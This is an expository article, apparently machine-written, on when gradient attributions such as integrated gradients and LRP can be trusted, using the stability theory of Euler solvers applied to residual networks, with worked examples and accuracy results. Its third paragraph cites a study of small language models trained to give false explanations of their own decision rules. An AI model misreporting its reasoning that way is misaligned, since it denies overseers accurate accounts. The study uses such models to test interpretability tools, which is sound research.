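# Numerical stability theory as a test of when gradient attributions can be trusted

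## Gradient attributions and the reading of layers as time steps

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers, each of which applies a fairly simple function to what it receives. Gradient attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a particular output. They compute derivatives of the output backward through the layers to get one score for each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a measurement. They can also stop partway and score an internal component.

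Gradient attributions take little compute, but they sometimes look like noise. Numerical analysis, the branch of mathematics that studies algorithms for continuous problems, has a well-developed theory of when a long chain of small steps amplifies errors. The layers of a residual network, a common type of neural network, have the same form as these steps, so we might be able to use the theory to tell in advance which attributions to trust.

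Knowing when to trust gradient attributions is useful because they can help predict a model's decisions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules over ten labelled fields. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some learned to give a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain themselves. Another AI system then saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict more. Where the model's own explanation was missing or false, gradient-based scores raised the accuracy of those predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, while several other tools for reading a model's internals gave no reliable benefit. The gain is modest and the rules were simple, with at most four fields each, but the gradients did contain usable information about what drove the decisions.

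### From the plain gradient to relevance

The plain gradient gives the i-th input feature xᵢ the score ∂f/∂xᵢ, where f(x) is the output being explained (for a classifier, usually the score of one class). This derivative is the rate at which the output changes as xᵢ changes and the other features stay fixed.

Input times gradient multiplies this rate by the feature's value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a forecast of capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment has the higher gradient score. But if someone puts 100 into the first and 1 into the second, 105 of the total comes from the first and 10 from the second.

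Both scores use the derivative at a single point. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the derivative along the straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. The scores can depend heavily on the baseline. For f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, get scores of ½ and ½ from the baseline (0, 0), but 0 and 1 from (1, 0).

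Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output itself instead of its derivative. It treats the output value as a quantity of "relevance" and shares it out backward, layer by layer. Suppose unit j in one layer receives the weighted sum zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where aᵢ is the activation of unit i in the layer below, wᵢⱼ is a weight and bⱼ is a constant called the bias. The epsilon rule gives unit i the relevance

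Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] · Rⱼ

Each unit in the layer below receives a share proportional to its contribution. The stabilizer ε, a small positive number, keeps the fraction from becoming very large when zⱼ is close to zero.

With ε = 0, and in a network whose only nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit (ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero), this rule is equivalent to input times gradient. If we write each relevance as an activation times a factor, Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ, the rule becomes Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(aⱼ/zⱼ)cⱼ, so cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(aⱼ/zⱼ)cⱼ. For a ReLU, the ratio aⱼ/zⱼ is 1 when zⱼ is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is the derivative of the ReLU. The recursion for c is therefore the chain rule, and starting from c = 1 at the output, it gives cᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ at the input.

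The argument depends on the ReLU. Ancona and colleagues show that for other nonlinearities, LRP still follows a chain rule but replaces each unit's derivative with the ratio of its output to its input. A sigmoid unit that receives 0.01 outputs about 0.5, so the ratio is about 50, while the derivative is 0.25. In their experiments, the relevance concentrated on a few features. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) also writes LRP in matrix form with modified derivatives. These matrices generally differ from the network's own derivatives, so a stability result for the gradient applies to LRP only where they match.

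### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), f = 3h₁ − h₂

At x = (2, 1) the hidden units equal 2 and 3, and the output is 6 − 3 = 3. Both units are active, so the gradient is 3·1 − 1·2 = 1 with respect to x₁ and 3·1 − 1·(−1) = 4 with respect to x₂.

LRP starts with the output's relevance of 3 and splits it into 6 for h₁ and −3 for h₂, matching their contributions to the output. Unit h₁ received 2 from x₁, 1 from x₂ and −1 from the bias, for a total of 2, so it sends back 6 to x₁ and 3 to x₂. Unit h₂ received 4 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, for a total of 3, so it sends back −4 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The total relevance is 2 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, the same as input times gradient.

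Integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) gives a different answer. Along the line (2t, t), the first hidden unit is inactive until t = ⅓. The gradient is (−2, 1) before that point and (1, 4) after it, so its average along the line is (0, 3).

| Score | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 4 | |
| Input times gradient | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| LRP with ε = 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| LRP with ε = 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
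| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Fall in output on setting the feature to 0 | 3 | 4 | |

The example also settles a disagreement about whether biases break the match between LRP and input times gradient. Sarpong and Commey write that they do, whereas Ancona and colleagues prove the match without excluding biases. The network above has a bias, and the match holds because the denominator zⱼ includes it. However, the scores add up to 6 rather than to the output, 3, because the remaining −3 goes to the bias. If the denominator omitted the bias, the relevances would be 0 and 3, which add up to the output but don't equal input times gradient.

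The stabilizer also weakens what passes through a unit, multiplying it by |z|/(|z| + ε). This factor is close to 1 when |z| is much larger than ε, but it is one half when |z| = ε. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends computing the rule as gradient times input, which needs no stabilizer because it involves no division. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) keeps a fairly large ε of 0.1, and the damping makes its scores smoother.

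### Exactness, stability and faithfulness

People who ask whether an attribution can be trusted may be asking about any of three properties, and an attribution can have one without the others.

A computed gradient is exact if it is the true derivative of the function it is supposed to describe. Standard software differentiates a network exactly, apart from rounding error. But whether a gradient is exact depends on which function is meant. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network, but not of the network itself.

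Attribution stability means that the scores change little when the input changes little. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure it with max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution φ within a radius r of the input:

SENS(φ, x, r) = max over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖

Low max-sensitivity is desirable, but it is not enough to make an explanation useful. Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that gives the same scores for every input has a max-sensitivity of zero and is worthless.

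An attribution is faithful if it predicts how the output changes when someone actually changes an input or a component. Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to define because an input can be changed in many ways. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common tests. The first deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest, which should cause a large drop in the output if the explanation is faithful. The second keeps only those features, which should cause a small drop. The third, infidelity, perturbs the input at random and measures the squared error between the predicted and actual change in the output. They show that any two of these tests can rank a pair of explanations in opposite order. A claim of faithfulness therefore means little unless it specifies the intervention.

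*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this into its definition, which requires an attribution to predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance. It then concludes that gradient methods fail, because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes and people make larger ones. That conclusion seems too sweeping. Yeh and colleagues prove that the explanation with the lowest infidelity tends to the gradient as the perturbation of a single feature shrinks toward zero. A gradient can also be right for large changes if the function is linear over that distance. In the worked example, input times gradient correctly predicts that setting x₂ to zero will lower the output by 4.

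For x₁, the predicted fall is 2 and the true fall is 3. The gradient at (2, 1) is exact and perfectly stable out to a distance of about 1.34, where the first hidden unit switches off. But as x₁ goes from 2 to 0, the second hidden unit switches off at x₁ = 0.5, and below that point the slope is 3 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker case, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The gradient is zero at and near x = 2, so this score attributes no effect to the only input, even though the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2.

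Instability looks different, as in f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), a straight line with a tiny ripple. Its derivative, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), falls from 11 at x = 0 to −9 at x = 0.00314, while the output moves by only about 0.003. The gradient is exact but highly unstable, and it is useless for predicting the effect of a one-unit change in x. A constant score of 1 would be the wrong derivative at x = 0, but it would be stable and would predict the effect of that change to within 0.01. Deep networks can behave similarly. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) fed consecutive video frames of a weightlifter to an image classifier and found that the gradient of its "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself, an effect known as shattered gradients.

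### Layers as steps of a solver

A differential equation dx/dt = g(x, t) gives the rate at which a state x changes. Few such equations have solutions with explicit formulas, so programs approximate the solutions in steps. The simplest solver, forward Euler, multiplies the current rate of change by a step size h and adds the result to the current state.

A residual network does the same arithmetic. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to its input:

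xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + h · gₖ(xₖ), for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1

Here x₀ is the input, xₙ is the final state and gₖ is the function that layer k has learned. Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, added the factor h to the original design, which corresponds to h = 1. With this factor, depth corresponds to time, and a deeper network with a smaller h follows the differential equation more closely. Any residual network fits the formula, but whether trained ones behave like approximations of a smooth flow has to be tested empirically.

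The derivative of a layer with many inputs and outputs is a matrix, the Jacobian, whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j. Write Aₖ for the Jacobian of gₖ at the state xₖ. The Jacobian of the whole layer is then I + hAₖ, where I is the identity matrix, and by the chain rule the Jacobian of the network is the product

J = (I + hAₙ₋₁) ⋯ (I + hA₁)(I + hA₀)

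A small error δ in the input changes the final state by approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the final state with respect to the input. Someone solving a differential equation numerically cares about this quantity because they want rounding errors to shrink instead of growing.

Attribution runs the other way. Let the output be f = s(xₙ), a single number read off the final state, and let λₙ be the gradient of s with respect to xₙ. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in networks, applies the rule λₖ = (I + hAₖ)ᵀλₖ₊₁ from the last layer to the first, where ᵀ marks the transpose (rows and columns swapped). The result is

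∇f(x₀) = λ₀ = (I + hA₀)ᵀ(I + hA₁)ᵀ ⋯ (I + hAₙ₋₁)ᵀλₙ = Jᵀλₙ

The vector λₖ is the adjoint, the sensitivity of the output to the state at layer k. In continuous time it obeys dλ/dt = −A(t)ᵀλ, which a solver integrates backward from the final time.

The forward and backward calculations thus use a matrix and its transpose, which stretch vectors by the same set of factors. Every real matrix can be written as J = UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the stretching factors, called singular values. Transposing gives Jᵀ = VΣᵀUᵀ, which has the same singular values. If σ is the largest of them, then ‖Jδ‖ ≤ σ‖δ‖ and ‖Jᵀλₙ‖ ≤ σ‖λₙ‖. Any bound on how much a solver can magnify an error therefore also bounds how much backpropagation can magnify a gradient. Haber and Ruthotto use this link between exploding gradients and unstable outputs to design networks that train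 well, and applying it to attributions goes beyond that use.

The shared factors apply to different directions, however. Suppose two layers each have I + hA equal to the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Their product J has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and its singular values are about 2.41 and 0.41. An input error of (1, 0) comes out as (1, 0), so it doesn't grow. But an output that reads only the first component of the final state has the gradient (1, 2), which is more than twice as long as the vector that backpropagation started from. A forward run with one perturbed input can therefore show no error growth even when the gradient grows.

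Bounds of this kind can come from the layers alone. *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2025) assumes that each layer's correction pulls nearby states together at a rate of at least m, and that no Aₖ stretches any vector by more than a factor of M. Expanding the squared length of (I + hAₖ)v for a unit vector v then shows that it is at most c² = 1 − 2hm + h²M², so n layers stretch a vector by at most a factor of cⁿ. With m = 1, M = 2 and h = 0.25, c is about 0.87, and after 20 layers a gradient keeps less than 6% of its starting length.

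The hypothesis is that some such stability quantity, computed from the layers, predicts which attributions are noise. Where it predicts noise, max-sensitivity should be high or predictions of real interventions should be poor, and where it does not, neither should be true. The quantity could fail by flagging reliable attributions or by missing noisy ones. The function f(x) = 1000x has an enormous gradient, yet its attribution is the same everywhere and predicts every change correctly. The rippled line has a gradient that never exceeds 11 in size but reverses sign every few thousandths of a unit. A bound on σ limits the length of Jᵀλₙ at each input, but it does not otherwise limit how far the gradient can turn between neighbouring inputs. That depends on how fast the matrices Aₖ and the vector λₙ change with the input.

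## What a step-size condition guarantees about backpropagated gradients

Numerical analysts usually begin with the simplest equation that can grow or decay, dx/dt = λx, which they call the test equation. Here λ is a fixed number, unlike the adjoint vectors λₖ. Over an interval of length h, the exact solution multiplies the state by e^(hλ), while forward Euler multiplies it by 1 + hλ. After n Euler steps, the derivative of the final state with respect to the initial one is (1 + hλ)ⁿ, which stays bounded as n grows only if

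|1 + hλ| ≤ 1

For y′ = λy with a negative real λ, Euler's method is stable only if the step size h is at most 2/|λ|. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, work through the case λ = −1. Each Euler step multiplies errors by 1 − h, which has absolute value at most 1 only when h is between 0 and 2. With h = 2.5, errors are multiplied by −1.5 at each step, even though they shrink under the exact equation.

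When λ is complex, which describes rotation, the condition confines hλ to a disc of radius 1 centred on −1, the stability region of forward Euler. This disc touches the imaginary axis only at zero, so forward Euler amplifies a pure rotation, whose λ is imaginary, at every step size. For a frictionless oscillator, Ehrhardt and colleagues give the energy after n steps as (1 + h²)ⁿ times its true, constant value. With h = 0.1, each layer of the corresponding network lengthens a gradient by 0.5%, and 500 layers lengthen it twelvefold.

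### From one number to a layer's Jacobian

In a residual network, the matrix Aₖ takes the place of λ, and it can pull states together in one direction while pushing them apart in another. The contraction bound in *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* therefore rests on two assumptions about every layer at every input. For all unit vectors v,

vᵀAₖv ≤ −m and ‖Aₖv‖ ≤ M, with m > 0

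The first assumption, that each layer's correction pulls nearby states together, is called dissipativity. It is equivalent to requiring the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of Aₖ, (Aₖ + Aₖᵀ)/2, to be at most −m, because vᵀAₖv depends only on that part. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector whose direction it preserves.) This largest eigenvalue is the logarithmic norm of Aₖ.

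Written out in full, the expansion behind the bound is

‖(I + hAₖ)v‖² = 1 + 2h·vᵀAₖv + h²‖Aₖv‖² ≤ 1 − 2hm + h²M²

Call the right-hand side q. The term −2hm comes from the contraction, and h²M² allows for the solver overshooting. The contraction wins, making q less than 1, exactly when 0 < h < 2m/M². Each layer then multiplies lengths by at most √q, so ‖J‖ ≤ q^(n/2) for n layers. The same limit applies to backpropagation:

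‖∇f(x₀)‖ ≤ (1 − 2hm + h²M²)^(n/2) · ‖∇s(xₙ)‖

With m = 0.5 and M = 2, the step size must be below 0.25. At h = 0.1, q is 1 − 0.1 + 0.04 = 0.94, and the bound after 50 layers is 0.94²⁵, or about 0.21. The exact flow over the same total time of 5 has a tighter bound of e^(−2.5), or about 0.08. At h = 0.3, q rises to 1.06 and the 50-layer bound rises to 4.3. Gradients don't necessarily grow at this step size, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

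The bound can be loose even when the condition holds. One of Haber and Ruthotto's small example networks has ten identical layers with h = 0.1. Near the origin, each Aₖ has rows (−2, 2) and (0, −2), which gives m = 1 and M ≈ 3.24. The bound on the norm of J is then 0.61, while multiplying the layer Jacobians directly gives a norm of 0.31.

### What the bound means for attributions

If the gradient of the readout s has norm at most G, then no feature's gradient score can exceed q^(n/2)·G in absolute value. The gradient also can't change by more than twice that amount between any two inputs, which limits max-sensitivity. But a low max-sensitivity doesn't guarantee a stable ranking of the features, because dividing a network's output by 1,000 also divides its max-sensitivity by 1,000 while leaving the ranking as erratic as before.

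Strong contraction makes attributions vanish. With the same m, M and h as above, 500 layers reduce the bound to about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The tiny gradient is correct, since the final state hardly depends on the input. But it does little to explain what drove a decision, because the network can hardly distinguish one input from another. Haber and Ruthotto point out that such a network is also hard to train, because the gradients with respect to its weights vanish too. Ehrhardt and colleagues call contractivity "pretty restrictive" because a contractive flow that doesn't change with time takes every starting point to the same equilibrium.

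A classifier may have to separate inputs that are close together. If two images are a distance d apart and their scores must differ by Δ, the gradient must have a length of at least Δ/d somewhere on the line between them. For images 0.5 apart whose scores differ by 5, that length is at least 10. Such a classifier could still use the contracting layers in the 50-layer example, but its readout would need a slope of at least 47 to compensate for them.

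*Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (De Marinis, Murari and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off in networks made of a linear map, a neural ODE and a second linear map. A neural ODE is a differential equation whose rate of change is given by a neural network, and it corresponds to residual layers with infinitely small steps. The paper proves that these networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region even if we limit how much the neural ODE expands distances, or instead limit the size of the weights in the linear maps. Limiting both makes the networks less expressive. A stability bound on the residual layers alone therefore doesn't bound the whole network's attributions, because the linear maps may have large weights.

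A network can also allow some expansion by alternating two kinds of layer. *Deep learning and numerical analysis* (Celledoni, 2025) describes networks that alternate between contracting layers x − h₁Pᵀσ(Px + p) and expanding layers x + h₂Qᵀσ(Qx + q), where PᵀP = QᵀQ = I and the activation function σ has a slope of ½ or 1. With h₁ = ½, a contracting layer multiplies distances by at most ¾. With h₂ = ⅓, an expanding layer multiplies them by at most 4/3. The pair therefore never increases a distance, although the dissipativity assumption fails in every second layer.

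### A stable step with the wrong sign

The Euler condition limits the size of the factor 1 + hλ but lets it be negative.

| hλ | Euler factor, 1 + hλ | Exact factor, e^(hλ) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.37 |
| −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.22 |
| −2 | −1 | 0.14 |
| −2.5 | −1.5 | 0.08 |

The exact flow always multiplies the gradient by a positive factor, because two solutions of a one-dimensional equation cannot cross. A long Euler step can carry one solution past the other, which makes the factor negative. At hλ = −1.5, the solver is stable, but the gradient of a one-layer network is −0.5, compared with about 0.22 for the exact flow. The gradient is 0.25 with two such layers and −0.125 with three, so the sign of the attribution depends on whether the number of layers is odd or even.

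The gradient of −0.5 is still exact for the network as built. Raising the input by 1 lowers the output by 0.5, and because this network is linear, the gradient also predicts larger changes correctly. It is wrong only as a description of the differential equation. This error matters to a scientist who trains a network to imitate a physical process and reads its gradients as facts about the process. Someone explaining a classifier's decision wants the network's own gradient, unless the classifier behaves the same with a different solver, which suggests that it learned the flow.

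In the test equation, halving the largest allowed step to 1/|λ| ensures that 1 + hλ is never negative. A similar rule works for layers of the form x − hAᵀσ(Ax + b), where A is a weight matrix and σ has slopes between 0 and 1. The Jacobian of such a layer is I − hAᵀDA, where the diagonal matrix D holds the slopes. It is symmetric, and its eigenvalues lie between 1 − h‖A‖² and 1, where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A, so none are negative when h is at most 1/‖A‖². For closely related layers, *Connections between Numerical Algorithms for PDEs and Neural Networks* (2021) derives a step-size limit that keeps the eigenvalues between −1 and 1, which still allows negative ones.

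Celledoni also gives a stricter condition, originally for proving that certain image-restoration algorithms converge. It requires h ≤ 2α/‖A‖², with α between 0 and 1, which makes a layer "averaged", meaning that it mixes the identity with a map that never increases distances. The eigenvalues are then at least 1 − 2α, so setting α = ½ rules out negative ones and would stop any single layer from reversing a direction the way the Euler step above does.

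Backward Euler, which evaluates the rate of change at the end of the step, has the factor 1/(1 − hλ). This factor is 0.4 at hλ = −1.5 and positive for every negative λ. But each step requires solving an equation, whereas an ordinary residual layer computes its correction directly from its input.

### Growth that eigenvalues miss

Haber and Ruthotto's stability condition requires |1 + hλᵢ| ≤ 1 for every eigenvalue λᵢ of each layer's Aₖ, and they add that the weights should change slowly from layer to layer. Eigenvalues determine what happens when the same layer acts many times. Singular values determine how much a few layers can stretch a vector, and the largest singular value can be much bigger than any eigenvalue. For normal matrices, whose eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another, the singular values equal the magnitudes of the eigenvalues.

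For a non-normal example, let every Aₖ have rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1), with h = 0.1. Both eigenvalues of I + hAₖ are 0.9, so the layers pass the eigenvalue test. But the product of n layers has rows (0.9ⁿ, n·0.9ⁿ⁻¹) and (0, 0.9ⁿ). Its upper-right entry climbs to 3.87 after ten layers and doesn't fall below 1 until the 35th. This temporary increase is called transient growth. If the output of a ten-layer network is the first component of the final state, its gradient is (0.35, 3.87). The residual bound doesn't apply because the symmetric part of Aₖ has an eigenvalue of 4, so no positive m exists.

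Smaller steps don't solve the problem. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026), which concerns networks that forecast a system one step at a time, shows that a short enough step is nearly normal, with singular values that differ from 1 only in proportion to the step size. But covering the same total time takes more of these steps, and their small stretches accumulate. In the example, the exact flow has an upper-right entry of 10t·e^(−t), which still peaks at 3.68.

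Transient growth can occur even with random matrices. *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (2018) analyses networks with random connections of strength g. Their activity is stable when g is below 1, but when g is between 1/√2 (about 0.71) and 1, they strongly amplify some inputs before the activity dies away. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) finds the same effect in the steps of a training algorithm rather than in layers. In its simplest example, the eigenvalues have magnitude 0.949, but a single step can stretch a perturbation by a factor of 5.1, and some amplification remains for about 30 steps.

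Gradients can keep growing with depth when layers differ from one another. Suppose the layers alternate between the matrix above, with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9), and its transpose. Both eigenvalues of every layer are still 0.9, but each pair of layers stretches one direction by a factor of 2.34, so twenty layers can lengthen a gradient by a factor of about 4,900. *Structure preserving deep learning* (2020) warns that Haber and Ruthotto's eigenvalue analysis can mislead when the equation changes with time. In this example, the eigenvalues alone would suggest that gradients shrink. The alternating layers also violate Haber and Ruthotto's requirement of slow change, but that requirement has no numerical threshold that could be checked in a trained network.

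*Contractivity of neural ODEs* (Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues, 2024) uses the logarithmic norm instead, and computes its worst case over all the slopes that the activation functions can take. In Haber and Ruthotto's network with rows (−2, 2) and (0, −2), the logarithmic norm is −1. If the second unit saturates and its slope falls to 0.1, the rows become (−2, 2) and (0, −0.2), and the logarithmic norm rises to about 0.24. The layer then has no guarantee of contraction, even though both eigenvalues are still negative. In one of the paper's examples, raising the smallest allowed slope from 0.01 to 0.5 lowers the worst-case growth factor from 3.48 to 0.87.

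This growth alone does not make an attribution noisy. The layers with fixed matrices are linear, like the steep line f(x) = 1000x, so their gradient is reliable even after growing 4,900-fold.

### What stable architectures cost in accuracy

Haber and Ruthotto proposed building the stability condition into the network. One of their designs replaces a weight matrix K with ½(K − Kᵀ − γI). The antisymmetric part K − Kᵀ has purely imaginary eigenvalues, so it rotates the state. Euler's method amplifies rotations, and the small constant γ adds damping to offset this. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a 16-layer version had a validation error of 1.38%, compared with 1.53% for an ordinary residual network. The design doesn't guarantee that distances never grow. *Structure preserving deep learning* notes that the logarithmic norm can still be positive with antisymmetric weights, because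 the activation slopes multiply the rows by different amounts.

Ehrhardt and colleagues get a guarantee for layers of the form x − hAᵀReLU(Ax + b) when h ≤ 2/‖A‖². It comes from the layers' symmetric Jacobian, and Celledoni traces the general result behind it to a 1979 theorem by Dahlquist and Jeltsch. The residual bound would not cover these layers, because a ReLU can have a slope of zero, which makes m zero. During training, the program keeps an estimate of ‖A‖ and splits a layer into more, shorter steps whenever the weights grow too large. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, both this network and an ordinary residual network classified about 88% to 89% of test images correctly. The constrained network did better under adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to cause a mistake.

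The improvement under attack follows from the size of the gradient. A network's margin on an image is the gap between its two highest class scores. If the network never increases distances by more than a factor of L, its Lipschitz constant, then changing the image by less than the margin divided by 2L cannot change the predicted class. This guarantee requires only a bound on gradient size, so resistance to attacks is weak evidence that the attributions are stable.

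On MNIST, Guglielmi and colleagues found that adjusting an unconstrained network to be contractive lowered its accuracy slightly, from 97.07% to 96.84%. When an attack changed each pixel by up to 0.06, the contractive network kept 57.7% accuracy, compared with 34.3% for the unconstrained one. A more rigid design, with the flow −Aᵀσ(Ax + b), reached only 93.21% on unaltered images. Guglielmi and colleagues call this design antisymmetric, but its Jacobian is symmetric, so the result is little evidence about Haber and Ruthotto's antisymmetric design.

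The loss of accuracy seems to be larger on harder images. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), a training penalty on the Lipschitz constant slightly raised accuracy on MNIST but lowered it by 2.66 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The networks were small, with three layers, and the penalty discourages expansion but doesn't rule it out. *Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (2022) reports close to 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network that alternates expanding and contracting layers, but that network was trained without constraints on its weights.

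Strict constraints now work at a much larger scale. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one to two billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The networks' certified accuracy, the share of images classified correctly with a guarantee that small changes to the image won't alter the result, was up to 8% higher than that of earlier constrained networks. Because the comparison is with other constrained networks, it doesn't measure how much the constraint reduces accuracy at that scale.

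## Whether trained networks behave like discretized flows

The bounds on gradient growth in the previous section follow from the layers' Jacobians, so they hold whether or not a network approximates a differential equation. But we can only measure a network's discretization error, or check whether its gradient has the same sign as the flow's, if there is a flow to compare it with, and the Euler form of the layers doesn't guarantee that there is.

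### The distance between a network and its flow

In *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) study residual networks with n layers and a step size of 1/n, so layer k adds (1/n) · gₖ(xₖ) to its input xₖ.

A list of layers doesn't determine a flow, because it leaves open what happens between one layer and the next. They therefore take any smooth function G(x, t) that matches each layer at its own time, so that G(x, k/n) = gₖ(x), and compare the network with the solution of dx/dt = G(x, t). If L is the Lipschitz constant of G with respect to x, then

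‖xₖ − x(k/n)‖ ≤ C · (e^L − 1)/(2nL), where C = max ‖∂G/∂t + (∂G/∂x)G‖

The constant C is the largest acceleration of the state along the flow. Its first term comes from differences between neighbouring layers, and its second from the movement of the state. With 50 layers, C = 2 and L = 1, the network stays within 0.034 of the flow. If L is 5 instead, the bound rises to 0.59.

The bound may not shrink as layers are added, because C can grow with n. If neighbouring layers differ by a fixed amount D, then G has to change by D within a time of 1/n, so ∂G/∂t is about nD and the n cancels in the bound. For example, suppose the layers' weights alternate between 1 and −1 and each layer's correction is the square of its weight. Every layer adds 1/n, so the network adds 1 in total. If G interpolates the weights linearly, they pass through zero between layers and their square averages ⅓, so the flow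 adds ⅔ less than the network at any depth.

This example also depends on the choice of G. Interpolating the corrections instead of the weights would eliminate the gap, because every correction equals 1. Other networks have no matching flow. Sander and colleagues trained a 300-layer network to compute −x²/2, and its trajectories crossed. This function reverses the order of positive inputs, which no one-dimensional flow can do.

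The bound applies to the states, but attributions are computed from gradients. Sander and colleagues note that backpropagation through these layers is itself an Euler scheme for the adjoint equation, so gradients also converge at the rate 1/n, provided the layer Jacobians vary smoothly with both depth and state. Without that condition, two networks can have almost the same outputs but very different gradients, like the straight line and the rippled line in the first section.

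### Whether training keeps layers smooth

Sander and colleagues prove that training preserves smoothness in linear networks, where gₖ(x) = θₖx for a matrix θₖ. If the weights and loss are small before training, and neighbouring matrices differ by at most a constant divided by n, the differences stay of order 1/n throughout training. If the starting weights also approach a smooth function of depth as n grows, the trained weights do too, with an error of order 1/n, and the network converges to a neural ODE. The Jacobian of a linear network is the network's own matrix, so its gradient attributions converge to those of the flow.

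Marion, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks Towards Neural ODEs*, extend this to nonlinear networks. Each of their layers multiplies the state by one matrix, applies an activation function and multiplies by a second matrix. They start with the same random first matrix in every layer and set every second matrix to zero, so the untrained network discretizes the trivial flow dx/dt = 0. They prove that after any fixed training time, the weights of neighbouring layers differ by at most K/n, and the network approaches a neural ODE as depth grows. In their proof, K can grow exponentially with training time, but in their experiments the differences grew much more slowly.

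The theorem needs a smooth activation function as well as a smooth start. Marion and colleagues checked both conditions on CIFAR-10 using GELU, a smooth approximation of the ReLU:

| Activation | Starting weights | Test accuracy | Smooth after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Same in every layer | 79.9% | Yes |
| GELU | Independent | 85.7% | No |
| ReLU | Same in every layer | 88.1% | No |
| ReLU | Independent | 88.4% | No |

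The only nonlinear network that stayed smooth was also the least accurate. Residual networks usually start from independent random weights, so these results give little reason to expect an ordinary one to behave like a discretized flow. Marion and colleagues say their theory also covers a version with Lipschitz attention of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. That version would need the same smooth initialization.

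They judged smoothness from plots of individual weights, which can make a smooth network look jagged. Exchanging two hidden units within a layer, along with their weights, leaves the layer's function unchanged but makes the plotted weights jump. Jagged weights therefore only suggest that a network isn't smooth, and it is better to test what the network computes.

### The solver-swap test

In *ResNet After All?*, Ott, Katiyar and colleagues (2020) devised a test of whether a neural ODE has learned a flow. They train a model with one solver, keep its weights, and measure its accuracy with another solver whose numerical error is equal or smaller. If the model has learned a flow, the second solver follows it at least as closely, and accuracy should stay about the same.

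They trained models with Euler's method and with a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method (RK4), which combines four evaluations of the rate of change in each step. They tested each model with step sizes from half to twice the one used in training. They also tested the Euler models with RK4 and with the midpoint method, which takes a trial half-step and uses the rate of change there. The tasks were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a synthetic problem with three concentric spheres, where the inner and outer spheres belong to the same class.

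Models trained with long steps lost accuracy sharply when tested with more accurate solvers. Below a critical training step size, which differed between tasks, accuracy no longer clearly depended on the solver. Long-step and short-step models were about equally accurate under the training solver, so testing with that solver alone would not have revealed the problem. Models trained with solvers that adjust their own step size mostly showed the same pattern when the error tolerance was loose.

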